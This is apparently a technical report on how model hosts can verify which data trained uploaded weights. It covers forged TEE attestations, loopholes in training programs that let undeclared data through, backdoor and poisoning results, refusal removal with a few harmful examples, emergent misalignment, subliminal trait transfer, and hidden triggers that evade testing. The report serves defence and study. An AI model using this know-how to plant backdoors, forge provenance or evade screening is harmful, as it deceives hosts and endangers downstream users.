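Laminator includes a program that reads a dataset, calculates a statistic such as the proportion of women in it, and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. A host could replace the statistic with its own screen for harmful text. The program would run the screen on all 10,000 examples and sign a verdict, such as "no examples flagged". The training certificate would contain the same dataset hash, so the host would know that the hospital had trained on the data that passed.

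This verdict is better evidence than the number of suspicious documents in Sharif's sample record, where the signer could enter any number. Here the approved program calculates the number, and the hospital can't change it without invalidating the signature.

It also takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Running a classifier with a billion weights on 5 million tokens takes about 10¹⁶ operations, or 25 seconds at the GPU speed used earlier for replay. The proof would take an estimated five to seven days.

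The TEE can also keep the screening classifier secret from the customer. The host encrypts the classifier and releases the key only after checking the program's attestation quote. The hospital does the same with its records, much as GOAT's client sends its data key only after attestation. Without a copy of the classifier, the hospital cannot privately test rewritten examples until they pass. It could still learn about the classifier from repeated verdicts, so the program should screen one dataset per key and return only a pass or a fail.

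The hospital needs to know that the program won't send patient records to the host. It can read the source code, build the program and check that the result has the expected measurement. It can't inspect the secret classifier, so the program must prevent the classifier from influencing anything except the verdict.

Secrecy also makes the classifier's mistakes harder for the host to correct. When the host screens a file openly, a person can review borderline cases. Inside the TEE, nobody at the host can read the examples to decide whether the classifier was wrong, and an honest customer whose data fails may not find out why.

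### Loopholes in an approved program

A valid quote shows that the approved program was loaded, but the program may still contain mistakes. Duddu and colleagues give the example of training with differential privacy, where attestation can confirm that the program used the method but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

Some mistakes in the training program would let a customer train on undeclared data without breaking any hardware protection. For example, many training programs can resume from a checkpoint after an interruption. If the program doesn't confirm that the checkpoint came from the same run, the customer can supply one already trained on undeclared data. The certificate would still list the declared dataset and base weights and carry a genuine hardware signature.

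The screen and the training program can also read the same file differently. Suppose the screen reads the first 512 tokens of each example, while training uses 2,048. A customer could put harmful text after the first 512 tokens, and both programs would record the same dataset hash. The host can avoid this by preparing the text once inside the TEE and passing the same tokens to both.

A program that runs a customer's own formatting code or loss function carries more risk, and it has to hash that code so that the host can review it. Gramine's list of "allowed" files also needs review, because a program could load unchecked code or data from those files.

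A customer could do the most damage by taking control of the program after launch. Some Python file formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. If the training program accepts a dataset in such a format, the customer's code would run inside the TEE and could use the program's key to sign any certificate. The measurement would still match, because the processor took it before the program opened the file. A host can reduce this risk by accepting only simple data formats and keeping the program small, but the program still depends on large libraries such as PyTorch.

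When someone finds a bug in the training program, the old version's measurement doesn't change, and genuine hardware will continue to sign quotes for it. The host therefore has to remove that version from its approved list and decide whether to keep serving adapters that the faulty version has already certified.

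## Forged hardware attestations

People usually rent a machine with a TEE because they don't fully trust its operator. With uploaded weights, the host distrusts the customer, who may own the machine that did the training. A customer who owns it can open the case, attach equipment and replace the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.

Chip makers do not claim that a TEE can withstand this kind of physical attack. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's TEE for virtual machines treats the software managing those machines as hostile, but trusts whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. That trust is reasonable in a public cloud, where the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers. But when a hospital trains an adapter on its own server, the hardware is in the hands of the party the host wants to check, so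 the host has to consider physical attacks as well.

### Taking keys from protected memory

A server's memory chips are separate from its processor, so the processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to memory. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that place a device called an interposer between the memory and the rest of the machine. The attacks work because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. These repeated values can reveal a secret key.

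The most serious of the three for a host is *TEE.fail*, from October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They used it on fully updated Intel servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory, and extracted the key that Intel certifies for each machine. With this key, they could sign an attestation for any program without running it in a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

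Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They could forge the quote for the virtual machine that controls the GPU, and they took the GPU's own statement from a different computer. The verifier accepted that statement because nothing in it tied the GPU to a particular virtual machine. A customer could do the same while training the Llama adapter on an ordinary GPU.

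Researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server. The training program in the previous section also creates its own signing key, so a customer who read that key from memory could sign false training certificates even if the processor's built-in key remained secret. The quote behind those certificates would be genuine.

WireTap, by researchers from the same group, targeted older Intel servers with DDR4 memory in September 2025. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the attack took less than 45 minutes and also cost under $1,000. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret its members share. They recommended that such networks require more than a valid attestation for admission.

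Battering RAM, from the other group, also works on DDR4 memory. It makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets an attacker extract protected data. AMD had added a startup check against an earlier attack of this kind. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM avoids startup checks by creating the duplicate addresses while the machine is running.

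### Extracting a root secret with software alone

Shen and Qin developed an attack that needs no interposer. It works on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support the TEE that Asad and colleagues describe. The attacker must fully control the server's software and be able to replace its firmware, as the server's owner can.

Each Milan processor contains a secret root seed, from which it derives its attestation keys. AMD wanted a firmware update to protect users even if someone had stolen a key from an older version. The processor therefore hashes the root seed repeatedly, with more repetitions for older versions. In simplified form,

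s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

where H is a hash function and i is the firmware's security version. Firmware at version 10 receives s₁₀. It can compute s₉ from this, but not s₁₁, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash.

An attacker with the root seed can compute the value for every version. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on outdated firmware, using a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. They then extracted the seed by exploiting missing write protection in the chip's permanent storage. This let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so a report from an apparently updated Milan processor no longer proves that the update is installed.

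| Attack | Made public | Machines affected | Access needed | What the researchers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing key on AMD |
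| Shen and Qin's attack | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of software and firmware | Root seed for all attestation keys |

### How the chip makers responded

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, but kept the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations.

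An update could not solve the problem because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with microcode, the updatable instructions inside a chip. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the encryption so that servers could protect up to 1 TB. Sakurai concluded in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic.

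AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary because their attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The disclosure doesn't protect a host, since an attacker who has the root seed can keep forging reports after any update. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, so a host can refuse attestations from that generation.

### What a customer could do with one key

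Suppose a customer has extracted the attestation key from an Intel server and trained the Llama adapter with 25 hidden backdoor examples. The customer signs a quote containing the measurement of the host's approved training program, then signs a certificate listing the hashes of the screened dataset, Meta's base weights and the backdoored adapter. The host's random number doesn't prevent this, because the customer can sign a new quote for each number the host sends.

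A forged attestation passes every check in the previous section. The host sees the right program, the right files and a valid chain of certificates leading to Intel. Unlike a spoofed proof-of-learning record, the forgery requires no invented checkpoints and leaves no rounding errors to examine.

The customer can reuse the key to forge certificates for any dataset and any number of adapters until someone revokes the key. They could also sell forged certificates to people with no experience attacking hardware, so the host can't assume that only skilled attackers will present them.

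The stolen key also defeats the secret data screen, because the host would accept a forged quote and release its classifier to the customer. The customer could then skip the screen and sign a verdict that no examples were flagged.

### Accepting only machines in known data centers

All the interposer attacks require physical access to the machine, so a host could accept attestations only from data centers whose operators keep customers away from the hardware. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary attestation shows what is running but not where. They propose adding evidence from the infrastructure provider, assuming that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

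Google now offers a simple form of this evidence for virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that each quote comes with an identifier for the physical machine, which anyone can look up in a public registry of Google's servers. A second check ties the quote to one particular virtual machine. Flashbots, which runs TEE-based services for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the registry check to its verification software.

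This stops the forgery described above because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the customer's own processor, whose identifier isn't in Google's registry. To forge an attestation, the customer would need a key from one of Google's machines.

Google demonstrates the check on a machine without a GPU, so a host would still have to confirm where the adapter was trained. The approved program could require the GPU's attestation over the same encrypted connection it uses for training. A customer who can't enter the data center couldn't alter the program's answer or substitute a GPU from another computer.

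Customers who rent an entire physical server need closer checking, because they may control the software that manages its virtual machines. For this case, Rezabek and colleagues' system combines the processor's quote with one from a TPM, which also records whether that software is the expected version. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM, which is negligible for a 20-minute training run.

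The location evidence is only as current as the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a dishonest data center operator could remove a registered machine from the building and keep producing valid proofs. The machine would pass until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A bribed employee could also attack a machine in place, but would have to bring equipment past the guards and install it on a working server unnoticed.

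### Letting organizations vouch for their machines

Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organization vouch for its own machines. The organization reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. The host then checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation. As with Google's registry, a key stolen from another machine fails the check. The extra verification takes about five milliseconds, and the design covers TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm.

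If the hospital signed the certificate for its own server, the host would learn only that the server belonged to the hospital, whose staff could still open it. Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organization's machines. TEE Anchor therefore helps only if the endorsing organization is independent of the customer and keeps the machine where the customer can't reach it.

Intel is developing a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposes a standard format for the signed statement, which names a machine's owner. The verification software reports the name but doesn't assess whether that owner is trustworthy, so the host needs its own list of trusted owners. Endorsements last five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one early.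 Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes, and a host should require them, because a cloud company may sell or move a server long before five years have passed.

AMD can also give a registered cloud company a special attestation key, and reports signed with that key identify the company. But the processor's ordinary attestation key protects the special key on its way to the machine, so the root-seed attack on Milan processors could undermine this evidence too.

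For customers who must keep a server on their own premises, the Proof of Cloud Alliance offers a partial alternative. Its members confirm where a machine is and record the location in a shared registry. According to Sakurai, their methods include inspections by witnesses and electronic tags that show tampering. An inspection establishes where the server was that day, but the customer could open it afterward. The host could rely on the registration only if the server had seals that the customer couldn't replace and someone checked them regularly.

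### Revoking stolen keys

A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. A cloud company might notice that a server had gone offline or that someone had opened it. A customer who extracts a key from their own server has no reason to report it, and the host may learn of it only after finding a backdoor in an adapter certified with that key.

The host then has to reconsider every adapter that machine certified. The host usually won't know when the theft happened, so it can't separate the genuine certificates from the forged ones by date. Replaying the training would settle the question where the data is available.

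Sakurai notes that revocation through the manufacturer starts with a report and may take time, while an organization using TEE Anchor can withdraw its own certificate immediately. In Intel's system, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one, so a compromised identity can be excluded. A cloud company could reset every new server on arrival, in case someone had stolen the server's key during shipping.

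These measures limit the damage after a theft but don't prevent the next one. A customer whose machine loses its certification can buy another processor and attack that one. The interposer is reusable, so the second attack should be cheaper than the first.

### Replaying a sample of attested runs

The host could also wait until it has received the adapters, then choose some attested runs at random, request their data and repeat the training. If the approved program trained deterministically, a full replay would expose a forged certificate however few hidden examples the customer used.

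If the host replays a random 5% of runs, it has a 5% chance of catching a customer who uploads one false adapter. If someone used a stolen key to certify 60 false adapters, the host would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one. Random replays can therefore stop someone who sells certificates in bulk, but offer little protection against a single targeted backdoor.

The hospital can't take part in these checks if it isn't allowed to show the host its records. A second, independent operator could repeat the training inside its own TEE and compare the adapter's hash with the original's. As in refereed training, one honest operator could expose a false result, but the Ritual engineer's essay warns that each additional operator is another place secret data could leak from. If the hospital is willing to send encrypted records to an independent operator, it could train the adapter there in the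 first place.

### Where attested training remains credible

An attestation from a server the customer possesses should count for little more than the customer's own signature, which deters only customers with something to lose from lying. If the customer is anonymous, the attestation shows at most that they had a server, some skill and about $1,000.

Attested training remains credible on a confidential GPU in a data center that is independent of the customer. The host would check the machine's identifier against a current registry each time, refuse processor generations with known key extractions, and have the approved program verify the GPU. It would still have to trust the people who reviewed the training program, and trust the chip makers to protect their keys. It would also have to trust the cloud company to control access to its buildings, keep its registry accurate and not help the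 customer cheat. This requires less trust than an ordinary training service does, because the cloud company doesn't need to see the data or report truthfully which data it used.

A host with its own data center could offer customers a confidential GPU there and avoid relying on another company's guards. The hospital would upload encrypted records, and the attested program would train the adapter without showing them to the host. This restores the division of trust that TEEs were designed for, in which the machine's user bears the physical risk. The hospital would have to trust the host not to attack the hardware and extract its patients' data.

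## What provenance says about behavior

Suppose a host has perfect evidence for the provenance claim. For example, it has replayed all 1,875 steps of the Llama adapter's training, and its own adapter matches the customer's exactly. It then knows that

uploaded weights = Train(base weights, declared dataset, settings)

The host also wants to know whether the model will behave safely. To infer that from the equation, it needs two further premises:

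1. Screening finds the harmful examples in the declared dataset.
2. Data that passes the screen, used with these base weights and settings, produces a model that behaves safely.

A host that does the fine-tuning itself relies on the same premises. Microsoft's service screens the data and also tests the finished model, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't fully trust those premises.

### Harmful examples that a screen misses

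The first premise matters because a few harmful examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained rank-16 adapters on 5 to 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer. They then counted how many requests the models refused from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The ranges below cover up to three training runs.

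| Model | Harmful examples | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100 | 99–100% | 0–2% |

The training data in these runs contained only harmful examples. Five harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary ones would probably do less damage. Backdoors seem to tolerate more dilution, since the customer only needs to change the response to one trigger. On a seven-billion-parameter model, Lelle's backdoor had a 58% success rate with five poisoned examples among more than 500 clean ones.

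If a dataset contains 500 harmful examples and the screen misses 2% of them, 10 get through on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least five get through is 97%. To let through fewer than one on average, the screen would have to miss less than 0.2%.

The outcome also depends on what the host does with the 490 examples it catches. If it deletes them and trains on the rest, the other 10 stay in. Rejecting the whole dataset would be safer, but the host can't do that every time the screen flags something. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard, a public classifier for harmful text, flagged 0.6% of the examples in a cleaned version of Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. At that rate, an honest customer's 10,000 examples would produce about 60 flags. The host would have to pay someone to read them or set a rejection threshold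 above 60, which a customer with 25 harmful examples might not reach.

A determined customer can also make harmful training data look harmless, so a screen's miss rate on ordinary harmful text is a best case.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

The second premise can fail even when the customer means no harm. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, another common instruction dataset, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, He and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small part of the data. According to the summary of their result in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), more than 70% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after training on 100 selected examples, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones. The selected examples contained no harmful content, and many were lists or math questions.

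More recent evidence is mixed on how much an honest customer should worry. Wang and colleagues had a language model score answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 on AdvBench, close to its score before fine-tuning. Openly harmful training data raised the average to 4.64. But *DataRx* (2026) argues that earlier work may have underestimated the risk from fine-tuning on ordinary tasks.

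Wang and colleagues also built a dataset with no harmful content to weaken refusals. Llama Guard flagged none of its examples, yet the model's average score rose to 2.82. An honest customer is unlikely to produce such a dataset by accident, but passing a content screen doesn't guarantee that data is safe to train on.

Reddy and colleagues propose screening examples by their effect on the model instead of by their content. Let g(z) be the gradient for a training example z, and g(u) the gradient for an unsafe response u. A small training step on z changes the loss on u by approximately

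−η · g(z) · g(u)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes the unsafe response more likely, even if z looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues scored a public dataset of 939,343 examples with a compressed version of this product and removed the 20% with the highest scores. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated method of overriding refusals. Removing examples that a language model judged unsafe helped less.

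A host could add this screen to its usual one, but it would be hard to use as a rule for accepting datasets. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories. A customer would reasonably ask what was wrong with them, and the host could only answer that their gradients resembled harmful ones.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the data never mentions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer was code containing a security flaw that no comment pointed out. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers contained claims such as that AI should enslave humans, or harmful or illegal advice. The original model never produced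 such answers. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The same code can therefore be harmful or harmless as training data depending on the request that comes before it. A screen for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, such as Microsoft's, would be unlikely to flag either version.

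A host could scan for insecure code, but training on other kinds of data has also caused misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned.

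The largest replication found emergent misalignment much less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on the secure and insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and scored the completions. They counted emergent misalignment only if a model did significantly worse when trained on the insecure code than on the secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost none.

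They also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on bad medical advice was more harmful than training on insecure code. It led to significant misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained this way. This is partly unsurprising, because their test covers harm and safety, and a model trained on reckless medical advice learns to disregard both. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

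The exact rates should be treated with caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate can shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

A host can't easily predict the effect from the type of data, either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared models trained on different 5% subsets of one collection of bad advice. One subset produced misalignment in up to 60% of answers, and another in 20%. Insecure code would probably have little effect on the Llama adapter, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that data without harmful content produces a safe model.

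### Data that carries another model's traits

Many customers use one model to write training examples for another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that such examples can pass on traits that a reader would not see in them. They call this subliminal learning, and their main experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
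2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student chose owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

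Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. When they trained a student on the teacher's correct solutions to school math problems instead, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the comparison models.

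The effect occurred only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance Δ_T from the shared starting weights, and the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs on some inputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its first step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, so

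Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves at least partly in the same direction as the teacher, except in the rare case where the product is zero. This holds whatever the inputs are about. The theorem doesn't determine how far the student will move, so the trait may be too weak to notice.

In practice, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiments on open models with 10,000 examples, the same number as in the Llama adapter's dataset. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

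The behavior also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A host that tested this adapter with the default prompt would have found almost no sign of the preference.

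Screening the text is unlikely to reveal such a trait. Cloud and colleagues put the same number lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and its preferences did not change. This suggests that a language model reading the dataset would have trouble noticing the signal. The weights may be more informative. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the traits using only an adapter and its base model.

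Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from. The provenance claim shows which examples produced the adapter, but not who or what wrote them. A host could ask customers to declare which model generated their examples, and be more careful when that model was a modified copy of the base model. But the host would have to trust that declaration unless it also had evidence of how the customer generated the data.

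### The same data under different settings

The training settings and the base weights also affect what a model learns from a dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the misalignment shrank by 76.5%. In five of seven affected runs on open models, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no measurable misalignment.

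It is less clear whether a host could rely on these adjustments. Betley and colleagues concluded from their own training runs that stopping early would not be a simple solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. A lower learning rate may help partly because the model learns less overall.

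Changing the loss function can protect a model as well as harm it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a method called SafeHold, which adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for continuing to refuse. But a customer could also use the loss function to teach behavior that no example contains, as an earlier section noted. A host that knew only the dataset could not tell these cases apart.

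Behavior also depends on which weights are trained. When Lee and colleagues left the lower 18 of Llama's 32 layers unchanged, five harmful examples no longer had much effect, and the model still refused 91–96% of harmful requests. It refused 74–92% after training on a mixed dataset that was 5% harmful, but only 8–14% when the harmful share was 15%. A host could require those layers to stay unchanged to protect customers whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but a customer acting deliberately could include more. LoRA rank also affects backdoors. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32.

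The base model may matter most. Five examples removed Llama's refusals, while ten were not enough for Tulu or OLMo 2 7B. Insecure code had more effect on larger models, and subliminal learning requires a teacher with a matching base model. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict some of the variation in alignment afterward. A dataset that a host approved for one base model may therefore be unsafe for another. Proof of the full provenance claim helps because it covers the base weights and settings along with the data. The host can approve a particular combination and require a new review when any part changes.

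### What the host gains from knowing the data

A provenance proof lets a provider screen the training data behind uploaded weights just as it screens data for a hosted fine-tuning job, even when the proof can't establish that the model is safe. The screen will still miss some harmful data, but customers can no longer avoid it by training elsewhere.

The proof also records who declared which data. If an adapter later causes harm, the host can search the declared examples for the cause instead of guessing from the model's answers. The host can also retrain without the suspicious examples and see whether the behavior disappears.

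The host can also recheck datasets it has already approved. If someone finds a backdoor in a public dataset, the host can compare the hashes of that dataset's examples with those of every declared dataset and list the affected adapters. Without these records, the host would have to test every model again and might not know what to test for.

Some searches can find more than exact copies. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, a host could process about 94 datasets of 10,000 examples in an hour. To see whether gradients could identify the cause of emergent misalignment, they compared the gradients of misaligned models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time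 for a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%. A host could use the method to decide which examples to read first, but it is too unreliable to identify the examples that caused the misalignment by itself.

### Testing the uploaded model

A host can also test the model's behavior directly instead of inferring it from the training data. Testing doesn't depend on either premise, and it can reveal the effects of data the customer never declared. The host already has the weights, so it can run the tests without the customer's help.

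Common problems are easy to find this way. The odds of catching one follow the same formula as the odds for random checks of training steps. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, the host has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 14 answers. If the rate is 1%, the host needs about 300 answers for the same chance. A hundred AdvBench requests would easily reveal that Llama had stopped refusing.

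The host still has to choose questions that would reveal bad behavior. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so they would pass a test that only checked refusals. Scoring the answers is also difficult. Lee and colleagues counted refusals with a list of phrases and judged safety with Llama Guard, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers.

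Hidden triggers are the main weakness of testing. If no test question contains the trigger, the model will almost never misbehave, and asking more questions without it doesn't help. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three methods for reducing misalignment lowered its rate, but certain triggers still produced it, including some entirely harmless prompts.

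Lelle tried to detect backdoors by adding various phrases to prompts and looking for unusual changes in the answers. This separated 34 poisoned and clean adapters perfectly when the added phrases resembled the trigger. When they did not, it still found 83–87% of the poisoned adapters without false alarms. However, one of the detector's two measurements failed completely when the trigger was made of common words. Scanning the weights worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not much better than chance on the seven-billion-parameter one.

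In this case, inspecting the dataset would reveal more than inspecting the model. Each of Lelle's 25 poisoned examples began with the same odd phrase, followed by a malicious instruction labeled as harmless. A program searching for repeated phrases could find them, and a reviewer who understood the task would see that the labels were wrong. A general screen for harmful content might miss them, so the host would also need to check that the answers in a dataset are correct.

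| Problem | Provenance with a data screen | Testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples in the declared data | Finds most of them before deployment | Finds them if they change ordinary answers |
| A hidden trigger in the declared data | Can find it, if a reviewer or program notices the pattern | Usually misses it unless a test resembles the trigger |
| Undeclared data | Depends on how strict the training check is | Finds it if it changes ordinary answers |
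| Emergent misalignment | Often misses it, because the data can look harmless | Finds it with suitable questions |
| Traits from a teacher model | Usually misses them | Finds them if the tester asks about the trait in the right context |

Neither method is likely to find a trigger that the customer trained into the model with an amount of undeclared data too small for the training check to detect.

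### Attested test results

Sometimes the host isn't the right party to run the tests. An independent auditor may want to keep its questions secret so that customers can't train for them, or several hosts may want to share one audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for this that runs inside a TEE:

1. The model's owner and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation. The owner then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
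2. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, which prevents the test code from interfering with the rest of the system.
3. It signs a statement containing the overall score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE confirms that it has loaded a model with the same hash. It returns the answer with a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

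The last step is meant to stop a provider from having one model audited and serving another. zkLLMPoT, described earlier, also proves a committed model's score, but it uses cryptography instead of trusted hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The tests were slow and expensive because their TEE could use only CPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. A short audit would be affordable even at the CPU price, since 500 questions with 200 tokens each would cost about $6.

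Compression can change a model's behavior, so the audit result applies most directly to the compressed version. The TEE can sign a statement that it made this version from the original, but that doesn't show that the two would score the same. The compressed model had 51.4% accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the model on the GPU.

An attested audit shows that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a set of questions, while a provenance proof shows which data, base weights and settings produced the model. A model with a hidden trigger could get an excellent score, and the attestation would still be accurate. The attestation is also vulnerable to the hardware attacks described earlier if the customer controls the machine.

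The host can use the declared dataset to choose better tests. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when questions resembled the training data. For instance, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. The host can therefore copy the dataset's formats and system prompts into the tests, and try any phrase that appears unusually often in the data.

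## What a host could require and what it would cost

Hosts currently ask for much less than any of these proofs. AWS tells customers who import a model into Bedrock to supply weights and configuration files for a supported architecture, stay within a size limit and comply with the model's license. The upload options listed in Fireworks AI's *firectl model create* include a description and a base model but no dataset or training record. Together AI accepts adapters whether or not the customer trained them on its platform. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* sets limits on rank, file size and file names. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, encourages them to describe their training data in a "model card", but these cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to its *Building a model card*. None of these instructions require evidence of the training data.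 Microsoft screens the data when it does the fine-tuning itself, but it also lets customers import their own weights and run them on Fireworks' GPUs.

### Five possible rules

The table compares rules a host could adopt instead, assuming a data-center GPU rents for $3 an hour. At that rate, training the Llama adapter costs about $1, and replaying the training run costs $1 to $7, depending on how much reproducible arithmetic slows it. Under each rule, the host or a program it has approved also screens the declared dataset.

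| Rule | Customer's cost | Host's cost, besides screening | What the host sees | Whom the host must trust | Cheapest known way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Seconds of hashing | Almost nothing | The declared dataset | The customer | Train on other data and sign a false record |
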